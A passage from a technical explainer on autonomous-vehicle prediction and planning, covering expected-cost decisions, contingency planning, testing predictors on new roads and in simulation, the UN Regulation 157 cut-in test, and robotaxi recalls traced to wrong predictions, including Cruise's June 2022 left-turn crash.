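The plan can fail even when the path label is right. In one case, the ego vehicle is again in the right lane, and the planner has the correct path label, "lane change", but the speed class "keep". The target moves over and then brakes at 3 m/s² to stop behind a queue.

The target needs 10.7 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle has 30.7 metres in which to stop. From 14 m/s, that requires braking at 3.2 m/s² if it starts at once. Because it predicts that the target will keep its speed, it brakes at only 0.9 m/s². After one second at that rate, it would have to brake at 5.0 m/s² to stop in the remaining distance, after 1.5 seconds at 7.5 m/s², and after two seconds at about 17 m/s². The wrong speed label leaves the ego vehicle nearly as little time as mistaking the turn for a lane change did.

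This kind of error has happened on the road. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) from Zoox, a robotaxi company, its software could predict too confidently that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going when it was about to stop.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

With a probability for each class, the planner can calculate the expected cost of every action it might take:

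expected cost of an action = Σ over classes of P(class) × cost of that action if the class is correct

The planner then chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the left lane, and driving on carries a penalty of 100 if the target changes lanes and zero otherwise. Yielding carries a penalty of 5 whatever the target does, for the lost time and discomfort. If p is the probability of a lane change, driving on has an expected penalty of 100p, so yielding is better when p exceeds 5 per cent.

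Suppose the classifier gives a turn a probability of 80 per cent, a lane change 12 per cent and going straight 8 per cent. Driving on has an expected loss of 12 and yielding has a loss of 5, so the car should yield. A planner given only the most likely class, "turn", would drive on.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, and nobody can measure those exactly. The cost of 100 makes more sense as an average over everything that can follow from driving on than as the cost of a crash, which would then be no worse than 20 needless slowdowns. If one such case in 50 ended in a crash and the others had no cost, the cost of a crash would be 5,000, equal to 1,000 slowdowns. An engineer who thought a crash was ten times worse than that would have to lower the threshold to 0.5 per cent.

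When the ego vehicle is in the right lane, the planner must also choose how hard to brake. The penalties are invented, and the last column uses probabilities of 55 per cent for going straight, 35 per cent for a lane change and 10 per cent for a turn.

| Action | Cost if straight | Cost if lane change | Cost if turn | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 100 | 150 | 50.0 |
| Brake at 0.9 m/s² | 2 | 2 | 60 | 7.8 |
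| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The turn is the least likely class, but including it changes the best choice from gentle to firmer braking. With these penalties, firmer braking is better once the probability of a turn passes about 7 per cent.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) warn in *RACP* that the probabilities from prediction models are usually poor and that a planner relying on them entirely could cause collisions. If a model gives a lane change a probability of 3 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent, the ego vehicle in the left lane drives on at an expected cost of 10, twice the cost of yielding.

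### Keeping a way out for each class

Besides yielding or driving on, the ego vehicle can start with a movement that suits several classes and decide between them when it knows more. This is called *contingency planning*. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with reactive planning, in which the car follows its normal plan until it detects a cut-in. A reactive planner can't prevent a collision if it detects the cut-in too late for braking to work.

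A contingency plan has a shared first segment and then a separate branch for each class. Mustafa and colleagues write the problem as minimising

J_shared(first segment) + Σ over classes of P(class) × J(branch for that class)

where J is the cost of driving that part of the plan. The first segment has to be safe for every class under consideration, while each branch has to suit only its own class. The planner normally carries out only the first moment of the plan and then recalculates everything with new measurements.

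For the ego vehicle in the left lane, the first segment could be decelerating at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds, which reduces its speed by 1 m/s. If the target turns out to be changing lanes, the ego vehicle then needs to decelerate at 1.4 m/s² instead of 2.25 m/s². If the target turns into the side street, the ego vehicle speeds up again and has lost very little time.

Easing off also gives the planner more time to decide. If braking is limited to 3 m/s², the planner has to commit within 2.3 seconds at a steady 14 m/s, but can wait 3.2 seconds if it eases off. In the four-second lane change, the target's centre crosses the marking after 2.0 seconds. The extra 0.9 seconds could let the planner observe the manoeuvre instead of guessing it.

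*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that calculates this limit. At one simulated junction, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to predict the other vehicles' behaviour with enough confidence, but its preferred plan allowed a wait of only 0.9 seconds. It switched to a more conservative plan that left enough time. Without that step, the ego vehicle failed to cross the junction safely.

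They also ran 100 random merges with three other vehicles and compared several planners:

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the most likely prediction only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan that suits the four most likely predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Shared first segment, then two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

Planning only for the most likely prediction caused collisions, and requiring one plan to suit every prediction made the car give up more often. The branching planner avoided both problems and was the fastest. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. No collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, and the other drivers were simulated with a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead, whereas real drivers are less regular.

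Two branches were enough because Bouzidi and colleagues group predictions by their effect on the ego vehicle. For each prediction, they calculate the space the ego vehicle could safely use over the next four seconds. When two of these spaces largely overlap, the planner merges them and keeps only the part that is safe under both predictions. The planner therefore needs to tell a lane change from a turn only if they leave the ego vehicle different spaces. They do in the scenes above, so each keeps its own branch.

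*CoPlanner* (2025) also uses a shared first segment, but it generates many candidates for it and samples several possible futures for each one.

*Conduite autonome* (Adrien, 2026), an article on a French science news site, provides less direct evidence. It describes a planner that learned by trial and error in simulated traffic based on highD and received several possible trajectories for each nearby vehicle. The planner collided in 0.1 per cent of runs, compared with 0.7 to 2.7 per cent for four other learning methods. When a vehicle made an emergency stop, the rate was 1.0 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent for two of those methods. The ego vehicle also drove faster on average in traffic that was 50 per cent denser. However, the planners may have differed in more than their predictions, so the extra trajectories may not explain the whole improvement.

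Contingency planning still depends on prediction in two ways. It protects the ego vehicle only against the classes that have a branch, so if the predictor never proposed a lane change, the plan includes no response to one. Mustafa and colleagues add that the method relies on the true class being identified by the time the branches separate. If it isn't, the vehicle may follow the wrong branch and crash.

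It is also unclear when a planner may drop a branch. Zheng and colleagues argue that a possible cut-in needs its own branch, whatever its probability, until it is clear whether the driver will cut in. As an illustration, they suggest treating this as settled when one outcome passes 95 per cent. That leaves up to 5 per cent for a lane change, and 5 per cent is the threshold for yielding with costs of 100 and 5. With a cost of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.5 per cent, and a planner that dropped the branch at 95 per cent would drop it much too early.

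### Why not yield every time

The classifier's label can seem unimportant if the ego vehicle yields at a 5 per cent chance of a lane change, because a planner that cautious could slow down whenever a nearby car drifts, whatever the label.

The expected-cost rule shows what would be lost by doing that. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cars drifting left in front of an ego vehicle in the left lane, 100 change lanes and 900 turn right. A well-calibrated classifier gives 600 of them a 1 per cent probability of changing lanes and the other 400 a 23.5 per cent probability, so "turn" is the most likely class for all 1,000.

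| Policy | Times it yields | Lane changes it drives into | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely label | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Always yield | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Yield above 5 per cent | 400 | 6 | 2,600 |

The objection holds for the single label, which does worse than no prediction. But using the probabilities results in little more than half the penalty of always yielding. If needless braking did no harm, always yielding would be the best policy, so the strength of the objection depends on how much harm needless braking does.

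The risk of a rear-end collision depends largely on how hard the ego vehicle brakes. Suppose another car follows it at 14 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle slows to 8 m/s at 0.9 m/s², the following driver can avoid a collision by braking about as gently. If it brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill, the following driver would have to brake at 18 m/s², harder than a car can, and will hit it.

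Some crashes of this kind have led to recalls. Zoox reports that in April 2024, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcycle travelling between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the car.

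NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox conceded in its recall notice that the software may have "reacted over-cautiously", though it had initially considered the problem too rare and too minor to be a defect.

NHTSA also investigated Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* (2024) lists 7,632 reports of hard braking and 10 crashes, with four injuries. These totals are weak evidence of how often the cars braked needlessly, because NHTSA counted every hard stop, including justified ones. One of the causes Cruise named in its recall was a wrong prediction of where a road user close behind would go next.

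Regulators do not always require a recall for needless braking. NHTSA opened an evaluation of "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in 2022 and later closed it without any action by the manufacturer.

Crash statistics do not show how common the problem is. Rear-end crashes are one of the two main types in California's reports on automated vehicles, according to *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars in the United States from 2021 to 2024. Other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

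That could mean that driverless cars rarely hit the car ahead, that they get hit unusually often, or both. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could distort the ratio but finds no sign of it, because the driverless cars were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65 per cent. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, and counting stationary cars would miss many of those crashes.

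Too much caution can also stop the ego vehicle. A planner that must find one path that is safe against every possible movement may find none, so the vehicle stays where it is. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem. In the junction test by Bouzidi and colleagues, the planner that made one plan for four predictions got stuck at the entrance.

A stopped car may be harmless in a quiet street, but it can block a junction or end up in the path of an oncoming car, as in the Cruise crash of June 2022. NHTSA's 2026 call to action, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes driverless cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters. It doesn't attribute those cases to cautious predictions, and some of the cars had driven straight into emergency scenes. But the cases show that the harm from stopping depends on where the car stops and who is behind it, so a planner can't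 assign the same low penalty to yielding everywhere.

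## Testing on unfamiliar roads and with the planner running

A planner that yields when the predicted chance of a lane change is above 5 per cent needs that probability to be accurate in the town where the car is driving and with the tracks that its own sensors produce. A good score on recordings from the training dataset doesn't guarantee either. Testing on other recordings is easiest, so a team would normally start there, then test on damaged tracks and rare behaviour, and leave the tests with a planner until last because those need a simulator.

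### Other roads

The basic test is to train on one dataset and test on another. Datasets differ in frame rate, map format and object labels, so researchers have to convert them first. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) used software that converts them all to one format with ten frames a second. They trained trajectory predictors on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts, then tested them on nuPlan. The models predicted six seconds ahead from one second of history.

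The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six guesses. "Mini" marks a smaller version of the same model. The last column covers 50 difficult nuPlan scenes, discussed below.

| Model | Datasets used for training | nuPlan | Difficult nuPlan scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
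| AutoBot | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.18 |

Moving to nuPlan raised the error by at most 15 per cent, and AutoBot-Mini's error fell. Earlier studies found much larger drops in performance. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the difference to having trained on four datasets at once, so a team with one dataset should expect a larger increase in error.

It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from unfamiliar roads, because nuPlan may itself be easier or harder to predict. A constant-velocity predictor should show this difference in difficulty because it learns nothing from any dataset, but its results are mixed. Its average error fell from 3.89 to 3.00 metres on nuPlan, while its final error rose from 5.37 to 7.85 metres.

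These are also distances, so they don't show whether the models confused turns with lane changes more often on nuPlan.

The rule for labelling manoeuvres can change along with the road. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* uses lane numbers to determine the direction of a lane change in highD. Around the ramps in exiD, the lane numbers are out of order, so there it uses the sign of the sideways speed, averaged over a tenth of a second. This difference alone could lower the score of a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The study tests on sites held out within each dataset (two in highD, three in exiD), so its scores measure performance at new sites similar to the training sites.

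If the score drops at a new junction, a change in class frequencies may be the cause. Suppose one car in ten turned right at the training junctions and four in ten do at the new one. The correction for class frequencies in the section on data adjusts the probabilities without retraining. If the score recovers, only the frequencies were wrong. If it doesn't, cars probably move differently at the new site, and the model needs training examples from there.

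### Faulty tracks

A tracker in a moving car loses targets and confuses them. The table works through four common faults at ten frames a second.

| Fault | Example | What the classifier receives | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing frames | Three frames lost while a car moves sideways at 1 m/s; the software repeats the last position | No sideways movement, then a jump of 0.4 m | Straight, then a very abrupt lane change |
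| Noisy heading | A 5 cm sideways error in one position of a car creeping at 1 m/s | A heading 27° off | Turn |
| Swapped identities | The tracker exchanges two cars driving side by side | Two tracks that each jump 3.5 m | Two lane changes in opposite directions |
| Short history | A car at 10 m/s emerges from behind a lorry; the software fills the missing history with its first position | A standing car that suddenly reaches 10 m/s | Accelerate |

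The heading error shrinks as speed rises. At 5 m/s the same 5 centimetres turn the heading by only 6 degrees, so this fault does most harm at low speed, in queues and at junctions, where turns happen. Swaps are easier to catch, since no car moves 3.5 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. The check for these jumps has to come before any smoothing, which would make a jump look like a plausible lane change.

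A team can put these faults into clean recordings and compare the scores class by class. It should also watch the probabilities. Kılınç and colleagues warn that a model which treats filled-in values as real measurements can become overconfident, while throwing away every incomplete measurement may discard the first signs of a lane change. Their Gaussian mixture avoids both problems by averaging over everything the missing values might have been:

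P(observed values | class) = ∫ P(observed and missing values | class) d(missing values)

Missing values are easy to handle with bell-shaped curves, because the software only has to delete the corresponding entries from each curve's mean and covariance. The boosted trees in the same study use filled-in values instead. They lost very little accuracy in the earlier test with hidden neighbours, but that test kept all the data on the target's own motion.

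Hidden cars cause a further difficulty. Kılınç and colleagues enter a fixed default value where the target has no neighbour, and can add a flag for whether a vehicle is present. The flag is reliable in drone footage, but from the road a lorry can hide a car, so a gap that is unsafe to move into can get the same flag as an empty one.

Deleting frames at random imitates a tracker rather crudely. A *perception error model* does it better. It takes the true positions of all the objects in a simulated scene and returns what the ego vehicle's perception software would probably have reported:

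perceived scene = true scene + error

Engineers fit the error model to drives for which they have both the software's output and the true positions. Running the model takes much less computation than simulating every camera image and laser return, and the modelled error can vary with a target's distance, size and type, and with what partly hides it.

Each simulated tracking error should also depend on the one before. Suppose a tracker places cars with a typical error of 30 centimetres. If the errors are independent, averaging ten frames reduces this to about 9 centimetres. If the tracker has misjudged a car's width, the error persists and averaging doesn't reduce it. Lost targets should be simulated with the same dependence between frames. Suppose a visible car has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing at each frame, and a missing car has a 20 per cent chance of coming back. The car is then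 missing for 9 per cent of the time, in gaps that average five frames, or half a second at ten frames per second. Deleting 9 per cent of frames independently leaves gaps of little more than one frame, which almost any classifier could tolerate.

Piazzoni and three co-authors built such a model from nuScenes data and the open driving software Apollo, with separate statistics for different areas around the car and different degrees of occlusion. But a perception error model can reproduce only the kinds of error found in the drives it was built from, and it goes out of date when the perception software is updated. Average-sized errors may also not be the most harmful. Sadeghi and three co-authors searched a simulator for perception errors that score well on the standard measures but still make the planner fail, and they could construct such errors systematically.

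### Rare behaviour and other automated cars

Most recorded driving is easy to predict, with cars standing still or holding a steady speed. To find harder scenes, Bouzidi and colleagues looked for places where the ego vehicle's path crosses or joins another road user's path. They calculated

| d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂ |

where d is each one's distance from that place and v its speed. If the ego vehicle is 30 metres away at 10 m/s and the target 20 metres away at 8 m/s, they would arrive after 3.0 and 2.5 seconds. The difference is half a second, so one of them has to give way. Scenes where the difference fell to three seconds or less at some moment counted as interactive, and the researchers picked 50 of them.

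In these scenes, five of the six models had errors about 50 per cent higher than on nuPlan as a whole, a much larger increase than the new dataset had caused. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the harder scenes, though the ego vehicle's simulated driving may have contributed. A predictor can evidently cope with a new city and still do badly when two cars' paths conflict.

Some behaviour, such as driving the wrong way, barely occurs in any dataset. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one wrong-way driver in a hundred, a team would need to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss, and would have to stage or simulate most of those cases. Wang and colleagues recommend that the car also detect when a situation is unlike its training data, judge how serious the difference is, and fall back on a safer behaviour if necessary. The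 main failure to look for is a confident wrong label, because a classifier that spreads its probabilities over several classes at least gives the planner a reason to slow down.

Other automated cars are a newer kind of unfamiliar driver. The lane-change rules in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) give some idea of how they differ from human drivers. The car must signal before it moves sideways and keep signalling until it is settled in the new lane. It should also aim to keep its sideways acceleration below 1 m/s², not counting what a bend adds.

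That limit has little effect on how long a lane change takes. The four-second lane change from the section on labelling rules peaks at 1.08 m/s², so a car that obeys the limit would take about 4.2 seconds. The indicator matters more. In the earlier example with human drivers, a missing signal lowered the probability of a lane change only from 10 to 4 per cent. For a car that always signals, it should fall almost to zero, so a classifier trained on human drivers will overestimate the probability of a lane change when such a car isn't signalling.

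A more dangerous difference arises when an automated car prompts its driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond. The car then has to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which may mean stopping in its lane with an open road ahead. People seldom do this, so a classifier trained on human driving may well predict "keep". The hazard lights would be a clue, but a motion history doesn't include them. The size of these effects will remain unknown until somebody tests a classifier on tracks marked as human or automated.

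### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A test with the planner can begin on recordings. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed an early measure of this kind in 2020, for object detection. They ran a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how far apart the two plans were. The same idea works for predictions. If p is the probability of each action given the true future and q its probability given the predicted one, the difference is

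D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

The ego vehicle is again in the left lane, and a target is changing lanes into it. The planner yields with probability 0.95 when given the true future, but with probability 0.20 when given the wrong label "turn". The penalty is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. If the classifier makes the same mistake about a car three lanes away, the plan doesn't change, so the penalty is zero.

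Ivanovic and Pavone's *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, described in the previous section, reaches a similar result by weighting each prediction error by how strongly the plan responds to it. Both measures depend on the planner, so every prediction would get a perfect score if the planner ignored other cars.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, object that such measures are still computed on recordings, where the ego vehicle's new plan has no effect on other road users. They tested how much it helps to count only the errors on vehicles that may affect the plan. This improved the correlation between prediction accuracy and driving performance by only 0.17 with one planner and 0.20 with another, where the total gaps to be explained were 1.00 and 1.65 respectively.

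### Does a better score make the car drive better?

Tran and colleagues chose ten predictors, from constant velocity to large neural networks, and trained the learned ones on almost 60,000 scenarios generated by a simulator called SUMMIT. They then tested the predictors in the same simulator with two planners driving the vehicle, using 50 scenarios per predictor in every experiment. Two of the ten predictors were too slow for these driving tests. The RVO planner was simple and looked only a short time ahead, while DESPOT allowed for uncertainty and for the reactions of other road users. Driving performance was the average of scores for safety, speed and smoothness. Coming within a metre of another road user counted against safety, because DESPOT hardly ever hit anything.

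If prediction errors on recordings were a good guide, they would have a correlation close to −1 with driving performance. The published differences imply roughly these values:

| Prediction error measured | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| On recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| While driving in the simulator | −0.77 | −0.51 |

With the DESPOT planner, the vehicle drove better when using predictors that had larger errors on recordings, although Tran and colleagues rightly dismiss this result as statistically insignificant. Errors measured during the simulated drives were a much better guide to driving performance. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to a "dynamics gap". If a predictor forecasts that the target will give way, the ego vehicle goes ahead and the target may have to brake, which never happened in the recording. Each predictor is therefore tested on a slightly different sequence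 of events.

With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so −0.51 is not significant either if each predictor counts as one point. The evidence that recordings are a poor guide is stronger than the evidence for what should replace them.

Computing time was the other large influence. With the DESPOT planner and the simulator running in real time, the constant-velocity predictor, which takes 1 millisecond, had the best driving score, 0.753. LaneGCN, a graph network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When the researchers slowed the simulation to a thirtieth of real speed, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742, so most of LaneGCN's disadvantage had come from delaying the planner.

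*Closing the Loop* supports the main finding but revises some of the others. Bouzidi and colleagues ran their predictors in the 50 difficult scenes with two planners. One plans only for the most probable prediction, and the other is the branching planner from the previous section. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road. "Perfect foresight" means the planner received the other road users' true future.

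| Predictor | Planner using one prediction | Branching planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| AutoBot | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple motion formulas | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters than MTR and ranked fifth when tested on recordings, but it gave the best driving results with the planner running. That lead rests on few collisions. With the branching planner, MTR-Mini collided in one scene (2 per cent) and MTR in four (8 per cent).

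The planner had a clearer effect. Every predictor scored better with the branching planner, most of them by more than the difference between the best and worst predictors with either planner. With the simpler planner, collisions occurred in 12 per cent of scenes even with perfect foresight, so better predictions could not have prevented them.

Accuracy still matters up to a point. The simple formulas did as well as MTR with the simpler planner but came last with the branching planner, which can use several good predictions at once. The branching planner drove noticeably worse only when the average prediction error exceeded about 1.3 metres. The top hundred entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard are within 15 centimetres of one another, so their ranking is unlikely to predict which would make a car drive best.

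The two studies disagree about how much flicker, meaning predictions that change from one frame to the next, affects driving performance. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link. Bouzidi and colleagues found that flicker hurt the planner that uses a single prediction. The AutoBot models flickered most and scored worst with that planner, because the ego vehicle kept switching between plans. The branching planner was much less sensitive to flicker. Flicker may therefore matter mainly when a planner commits to one label.

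### Simulated drivers have to react

In *Closing the Loop*, the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. This keeps the comparison between predictors fair but removes the dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues consider most important. It can also produce unrealistic collisions. Suppose the human driver in the recording held 14 m/s, but the simulated ego vehicle slows to 8 m/s for a drifting car. The car recorded 10 metres behind continues at 14 m/s and reaches the ego vehicle's bumper less than two seconds after the ego vehicle has slowed.

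The usual alternative is to control the other cars with a formula. nuPlan offers the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The other values describe the driver: the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking b, the gap at a standstill s₀ and the preferred time gap T.

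Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes at 10 m/s, 10 metres in front of a car doing its preferred 14 m/s. With a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, the desired gap s* is about 43 metres and the formula gives braking of 18 m/s². That is twice what good tyres can manage, and it starts without any reaction time. Unless the simulator limits the braking and adds a delay, this driver can prevent a collision that the reckless lane change would really have caused. Replayed drivers introduce the opposite error, because they can cause collisions that real drivers would have avoided.

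The formula also doesn't cover a driver who speeds up to close a gap or hesitates halfway through a turn. SUMMIT models some unruly behaviour, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between simulated and real drivers. They also trained and tested their predictors on the same simulated drivers, an advantage that no predictor has on the road. A team can check a simulator by starting it from recorded scenes and comparing braking, gaps and lane changes with what people did. If the simulated drivers yield to cut-ins far more often than the recorded ones, a low collision rate in simulation is weak evidence of safety on the road.

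### The cut-in test in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 contains a legal benchmark for one of these situations. It has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original.

An approved car has to avoid a collision with a vehicle cutting in if three conditions hold. The other vehicle must be slower and keep its speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the moment of measurement, which comes when the outside of its leading front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. And at that moment the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the difference in speed, must satisfy

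time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The formula matches a car that does nothing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a target cuts in at 15 m/s, the speed difference is 10 m/s. The time-to-collision limit is then 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. With a gap of 13 metres, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds and the ego vehicle must avoid the crash. With a gap of 11 metres, this rule no longer requires it to avoid the crash, but it still has to do what it can to reduce the danger.

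In the four-second lane change used earlier, the tyre reaches the line about 1.5 seconds after the car starts to move sideways, so the movement has been visible for long enough. If the ego vehicle reacts only when the tyre reaches the line, with the 13-metre gap and the same 0.35-second delay, it has to brake at 5.3 m/s². If it predicts the lane change one second earlier, the gap is still 23 metres and braking at 2.6 m/s² is enough. The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent when braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash, so the earlier prediction lets the vehicle avoid emergency braking.

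Both cars pass because the test measures how a car responds, not how it classifies the target. A car could classify the target as "straight" until the target crossed the line and still pass if it braked hard enough, or classify it correctly throughout and fail by braking too late. The constant-speed condition also excludes the harder case from the previous section, in which the target moves over and then brakes. Because the regulation covers only roads without pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic, the test has little bearing on whether a car can distinguish a lane change from a turn.

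Two other clauses in the United Nations text come closer to requiring prediction. The car has to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles cutting in, but the clause sets no threshold. Before changing lanes, the car must also assess whether another vehicle may move into the same space, using evidence such as that vehicle's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. Classifiers in this field use much the same inputs. The text doesn't specify how often the assessment has to be right.

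### The newer UN rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, and each country, including the United States, can decide whether to make it national law.

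UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but that was too early for the first text. The United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to this text, which will probably become Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

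The new rules require driving at least as good as a competent human's, but as far as the published descriptions show, they contain nothing like the cut-in formula. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, finds no numerical performance requirements in it. One typical clause reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that both texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

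A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own tests of prediction and defend them. It must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible, including, presumably, that the simulated drivers behave realistically. It must also describe the conditions the car is meant for, such as road types, weather and other traffic. A cross-dataset test would help here, because a predictor's success in Phoenix, where it was trained, is weak evidence that it will work in a car sold in Naples. After launch, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities.

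## Crashes and recalls traced to a wrong prediction of another vehicle

In the United States, some evidence about prediction errors on the road comes from recall filings. According to NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026), a manufacturer files a Part 573 report once it determines that its product has a safety defect. The form has separate fields for the defect, its cause, the sequence of events and the remedy. Robotaxi companies own their cars and update the software themselves, so they have often replaced the faulty version before they file.

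Apart from the hard-braking recalls described earlier, companies attributed crashes to a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement in at least four filings between 2022 and 2025. Cruise filed two, and Waymo and Zoox filed one each.

### Cruise, June 2022: an oncoming car in a turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco entered the left-turn lane, signalled, and began turning into Spruce Street on a green light. This was an *unprotected left turn*, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction in the rightmost lane, which is for buses and right turns. It was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The street names and lanes come from the AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022), which reproduces Cruise's report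 to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The software predicted that the Prius would turn right, which would have brought it into Spruce Street together with the robotaxi, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the robotaxi stopped partway through its turn. The Prius went straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

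Cruise defended the decision, saying that a right turn was reasonable to expect because the Prius was in a right-turn lane. The company said its car "had to decide between two different risk scenarios" and took the one that seemed less likely to end in a serious collision. The police report listed the Prius as the "party at most fault" because of its speed in the turn lane. Cruise added that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns.

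The police finding establishes who broke the traffic rules, but not whether the prediction was good. The expected-cost rule gives some support to Cruise's argument about the two risks, since a front-end collision would probably have been worse than a hit on the rear corner. But the rule also requires a sound estimate of the probability of a right turn, and the Prius's speed was evidence against a right turn.

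A short calculation, which is not in Cruise's filing, shows how strong that evidence could be. The sideways acceleration in a turn is v²/r. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and the 10-metre radius used in earlier examples, it is about 32 m/s², more than three times what good tyres can provide on a dry road. The highest speed at which a car could get round that corner is about 9.5 m/s (21 mph), and an ordinary driver would take it at about 5 m/s. The Prius could therefore have turned only if it braked first, and the braking it needed depends on how far away it was:

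| Distance to the corner | Braking needed to turn at 5 m/s | Braking needed to turn at 9.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 40 m | 3.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.4 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| 10 m | 14.7 m/s² | 11.5 m/s² |

A car doing 40 mph 60 metres from the corner may still turn. At 20 metres, it is about 1.1 seconds from the corner and could turn only with emergency braking. To use invented figures, if 95 per cent of the cars in this lane turn right, and 1 per cent of the turning cars and half of the others are still doing 40 mph at 20 metres, then seeing a car at that speed there lowers the probability of a right turn from 95 to about 28 per cent.

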